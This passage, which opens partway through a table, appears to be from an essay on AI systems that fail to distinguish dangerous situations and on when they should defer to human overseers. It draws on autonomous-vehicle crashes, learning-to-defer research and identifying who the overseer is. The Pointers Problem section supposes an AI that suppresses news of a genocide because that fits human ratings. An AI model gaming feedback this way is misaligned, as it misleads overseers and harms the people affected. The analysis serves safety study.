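| It assumed that "other" objects stay still | Yes. The class covered both fixed objects and a walking person | It uses all earlier positions to predict paths |
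| It had no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Partly. People about to cross and people standing still had the same goal, but speed could separate them | It added the goal |
| It classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle | No. The model had a class for pedestrians | Newer software classified her correctly in a simulation |
| It waited a second before braking | No. It was checking a difference that it could represent | It no longer waits |
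| It would not brake hard just to soften a crash | No. It represented speed, but its braking rule ignored the benefit of a slower impact | It now brakes in such cases |
| The operator was looking at her phone | No | Uber added a second operator and a camera that detects inattention |

Fixing the two clear merges required no new sensor, because the car had measured her position many times. In Uber's simulation, the revised software classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, but the estimate from her walking speed supports the result.

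A second model can also help if it merges different distinctions from the first. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking system. Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber resolved these conflicts and left Volvo's system on during automated driving.

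The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators as one of the contributing causes. Uber had gone from two people in each car to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators at work.

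For the first 4.4 seconds after the radar detected the woman, the software predicted no collision, so it had no decision to hand to the operator. Only someone watching the road independently could have noticed the danger, but the NTSB cites research showing that the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its operator is to notice a failure.

### A dragged pedestrian and a stopped school bus

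A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 involved a similar mixture of failures. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

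Cruise's software could make the car either pull over or stay still after a collision, depending partly on where the impact was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified this crash as a side impact and so made the car pull over. The software had a separate response for the correct type of impact, so it had not merged the two. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car also misjudged its own position, another error that did not involve merging.

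The software did merge two other situations. It made the same plan for a person under the car as for a person no longer there, because it had lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact and, according to Koopman, its reasoning made no allowance for a person who disappears after being hit. The taxi finally stopped because one wheel was slipping. The software did not identify the trapped person as the cause, but this merge was harmless because stopping was right whatever caused the slip.

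The official findings of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern other kinds of failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes driverless cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of one such case, on January 12, 2026. The car stopped opposite a bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's software had a concept for the right distinction, but the worker's answer was wrong.

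The software update in Waymo's recall did not stop its vehicles from passing stopped school buses. *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, notes that most of the incidents in the agency's earlier investigation happened after the update. The new inquiry, opened in November, covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

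Some other recalls may involve merging. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers driverless taxis that may fail to detect heavy smoke, and so may treat a smoky road like a clear one. Waymo recalled cars in June 2026 because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. According to CBT News, the software sometimes prioritized avoiding other hazards and sometimes did not recognize the closure. Only the second problem could be a merge. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes another recall, in which cars slowed down for floodwater but might not stop, so they evidently could tell a flooded road from a dry one.

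### How many questions it takes to prevent one harm

An AI that can't tell two situations apart can't save its questions for the dangerous one. It has to ask about every instance of the merged state or about none of them. Suppose a share q of the instances are dangerous, and a person who is asked about a dangerous one recognizes it with probability s. Asking about n instances then prevents n × q × s harms on average, so each harm avoided takes

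1 / (q × s)

questions. If one instance in 10,000 is dangerous and the person is always right, that is 10,000 questions. Asking about a random half of the instances doesn't improve the ratio, because it halves the harms prevented along with the questions.

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The table gives a rough calculation that applies this rate to a fleet the size of Waymo's, which was driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in 2025. How often a car would have to hand a decision to a human depends on how broad the merged state is, so the table uses three assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the human always answers correctly and in time.

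| The merged state arises once in | Questions per week | Questions per harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 2 million | 10 million to 100 million |
| 1,000 miles | 2,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 100,000 miles | 20 | 100 to 1,000 |

If each question takes 30 seconds, the middle row comes to between 83 and 833 hours of work per harm avoided, which many people would consider reasonable for preventing a serious injury. The top row comes to between 42 and 417 years of full-time work, and the car would have to stop every mile to wait for an answer.

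The bottom row resembles Koopman's recommendation, for crashes like Cruise's, that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian should not move again without permission from remote staff. A similar rule could cover every collision, so the car would only need to detect that it had hit something, not that a person was trapped underneath it. Collisions are rare, and Cruise's car did detect that it had hit something. It is therefore practical for an AI to ask a human about a merged state if it can recognize some uncommon larger category that contains the danger. The Uber car had no such category, since cars pass objects of uncertain type all the time, and it had no time to wait for an answer.

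Human mistakes add to the cost. Suppose that one instance in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the person catches 90 percent of the dangerous instances but wrongly forbids 1 percent of the safe ones. Each harm avoided then takes about 11,100 questions and causes about 111 unnecessary stops. The 90 percent is probably optimistic, because someone who has correctly answered "safe" thousands of times may stop looking closely. The Dallas Observer reports that the self-driving company Avride had sixteen crashes in Texas over several months, and that a person was monitoring the system at the moment of impact in every one. (Nobody can tell from that number how many crashes the monitors prevented.)

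Asking a human can also help engineers find what the model is missing. Suppose they compare the dangerous instances with the others and find a cue in the sensor data that appears in 1 percent of all instances but 90 percent of the dangerous ones. If the AI asked only when the cue appeared, it would need about 111 questions per harm avoided instead of 10,000. The remaining tenth of the harms would still happen. But engineers need dangerous examples to find the cue, and when one instance in 10,000 is dangerous, the AI has to ask about some 30,000 instances for a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one.

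### Learning to defer

A developer can train an AI to choose which cases to hand over to a human. *Predict Responsibly*, a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, calls this learning to defer. A simpler system declines a case when its own confidence is low, while one that learns to defer is also trained to account for how well the human is likely to do, since there is little point in handing over a case that the human will get wrong too.

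Let x be the AI's encoding of a case, and let c be the cost of the human's time, measured in errors. If all errors are equally bad, the AI should defer when

P(AI is wrong | x) > P(human is wrong | x) + c.

Both probabilities depend on x, so cases with the same encoding always go to the same decision-maker. Suppose that 2 percent of the cases with a certain encoding are dangerous, and the AI labels every case with that encoding safe. A human would miss 10 percent of the dangerous cases and wrongly flag 3 percent of the safe ones. The AI would be wrong in 2 percent of these cases and the human in about 3.1 percent, so the rule would leave them all to the AI, which would miss all the dangerous ones.

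If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's errors do an average harm of 1 per case and the human's about 0.13. The rule then hands every case to the human, as long as the burden on the human's time is below 0.87 on the same scale. Reweighting the errors changes who decides, but it cannot send only the dangerous cases to the human.

Deferral can work very well when the AI's encoding does separate easy cases from hard ones. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a system named CoDoC. CoDoC learns from past cases when to accept an existing diagnostic AI's decision and when to rely on a clinician, based on the AI's confidence score. On UK breast cancer screening data, it gave 25 percent fewer false positives than the standard procedure,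 in which two clinicians read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 percent.

These figures come from historical records, so they don't show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the cases that CoDoC passed on to them. The score is also the only information CoDoC has about a patient. If a slow-growing and a fast-growing tumor receive the same score, CoDoC handles them the same way. The number of missed cancers could therefore stay the same while more of them are fast-growing, just as the average for collapsed lungs hid the untreated patients.

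An AI may also fail to defer to a human when its model has merged cases the human would distinguish. The robot arm could detect a missing feature because its owner's push didn't fit the features it had. An AI that decides for itself when to ask gets no such signal, and it may underestimate its own error because the people who labeled its training data merged the same cases.

### When the AI's own report hides the difference

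So far the human has been able to see the danger once asked, but someone who judges from the AI's summary may get only the distinctions the AI already makes. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country. Unless the AI already considers the genocide important, its pictures probably won't show it, and the person will rank that world about as high as a peaceful one.

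More feedback can make this worse. Suppose a few of the pictures show news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds very low. Three kinds of world are then possible:

| World | What the pictures show | Person's rating | True value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No genocide | Ordinary life | 0 | 0 |
| Genocide in the news | Mass graves | −100 | −100 |
| Genocide that nobody reports | Ordinary life | 0 | −100 |

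The person rated every picture honestly and accurately, but a rule that penalizes news of mass graves fits all the ratings perfectly. If suppressing the news is easier than preventing the killing, an AI that follows this rule will suppress the news.

Wentworth argues that asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of its pictures doesn't solve the problem. People can't work out everything an action will lead to, and their own picture of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's.

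One reply is to show people the raw evidence rather than the AI's interpretation of it. The Cruise crash supports this. The car's software recorded a side impact, but remote staff who received its video and audio recognized within seconds that this was wrong. Koopman quotes one account that describes the pedestrian "flung onto hood", with audible bumps. The staff had what they needed to stop the car, which had started moving before they connected. In Tempe, a display of the software's model would have shown a vehicle or a bicycle in the next lane, while a woman walking into the car's path was visible through the windshield.

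Raw evidence takes longer to examine than a summary, and someone still has to choose which part of it to show. Cruise's car first sent a three-second clip that showed the collision but not the dragging. A fixed rule, such as always sending every camera's view from ten seconds before a stop until the present, at least keeps the AI's own categories from determining the selection. So does letting people request whatever they want to see. Random selection works poorly for rare evidence. If one picture in 10,000 shows a sign of the genocide, 100 random pictures have a 1 percent chance of including one.

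A person can have good evidence and still give a bad answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker in Michigan answered "No", and its preliminary account doesn't describe what the worker could see. The wording of a question can also pass the AI's categories on to the person answering. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" prompts them to check for one thing. "Is it safe and legal to go?" might draw their attention to a child on the road, but it is harder to answer quickly. And some differences don't appear in any available recording, so the human can't detect them any better than the AI can.

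### Who counts as the overseer?

Deferral also requires the AI to identify the people it should defer to. "Overseer" is a concept in its model like any other, and it can lose its meaning when the model changes, as "carbon" did for the diamond maximizer.

Suppose a company trains a driving system to obey "the operator". During training, the operator always sits in the driver's seat, works for the company and has passed its safety course. The company then removes the driver's seat. A contractor in another state answers the car's questions, a passenger sits inside, and a police officer waves at the car from the roadside. Each of them has some of the features that always occurred together in training. The system may assign the contractor a probability of 0.6 of being the operator and the officer 0.4, but it can't resolve the uncertainty by asking the operator, because it hasn't identified who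 that is. Asking all the candidates won't resolve it either if two of them claim authority.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by tying control to a physical action rather than to a concept. Automated control of Uber's test cars ended as soon as someone braked, steered, accelerated or pushed down a red knob. This worked however the software classified that person, and it would have worked in Tempe if the operator had looked up earlier. But such a control doesn't distinguish the operator from a panicking passenger or a thief. It also requires someone to be within reach and to notice the problem without help from the AI.

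The AI could also treat stopping and continuing differently, stopping when any plausible overseer tells it to and resuming only when all of them agree. If three plausible overseers each wrongly ordered a stop 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, the car would stop needlessly about 3 percent of the time. That may be acceptable for a taxi that can park safely. But where stopping is itself dangerous, as when a machine is supporting a patient's breathing, the AI would need to identify correctly who is in charge.
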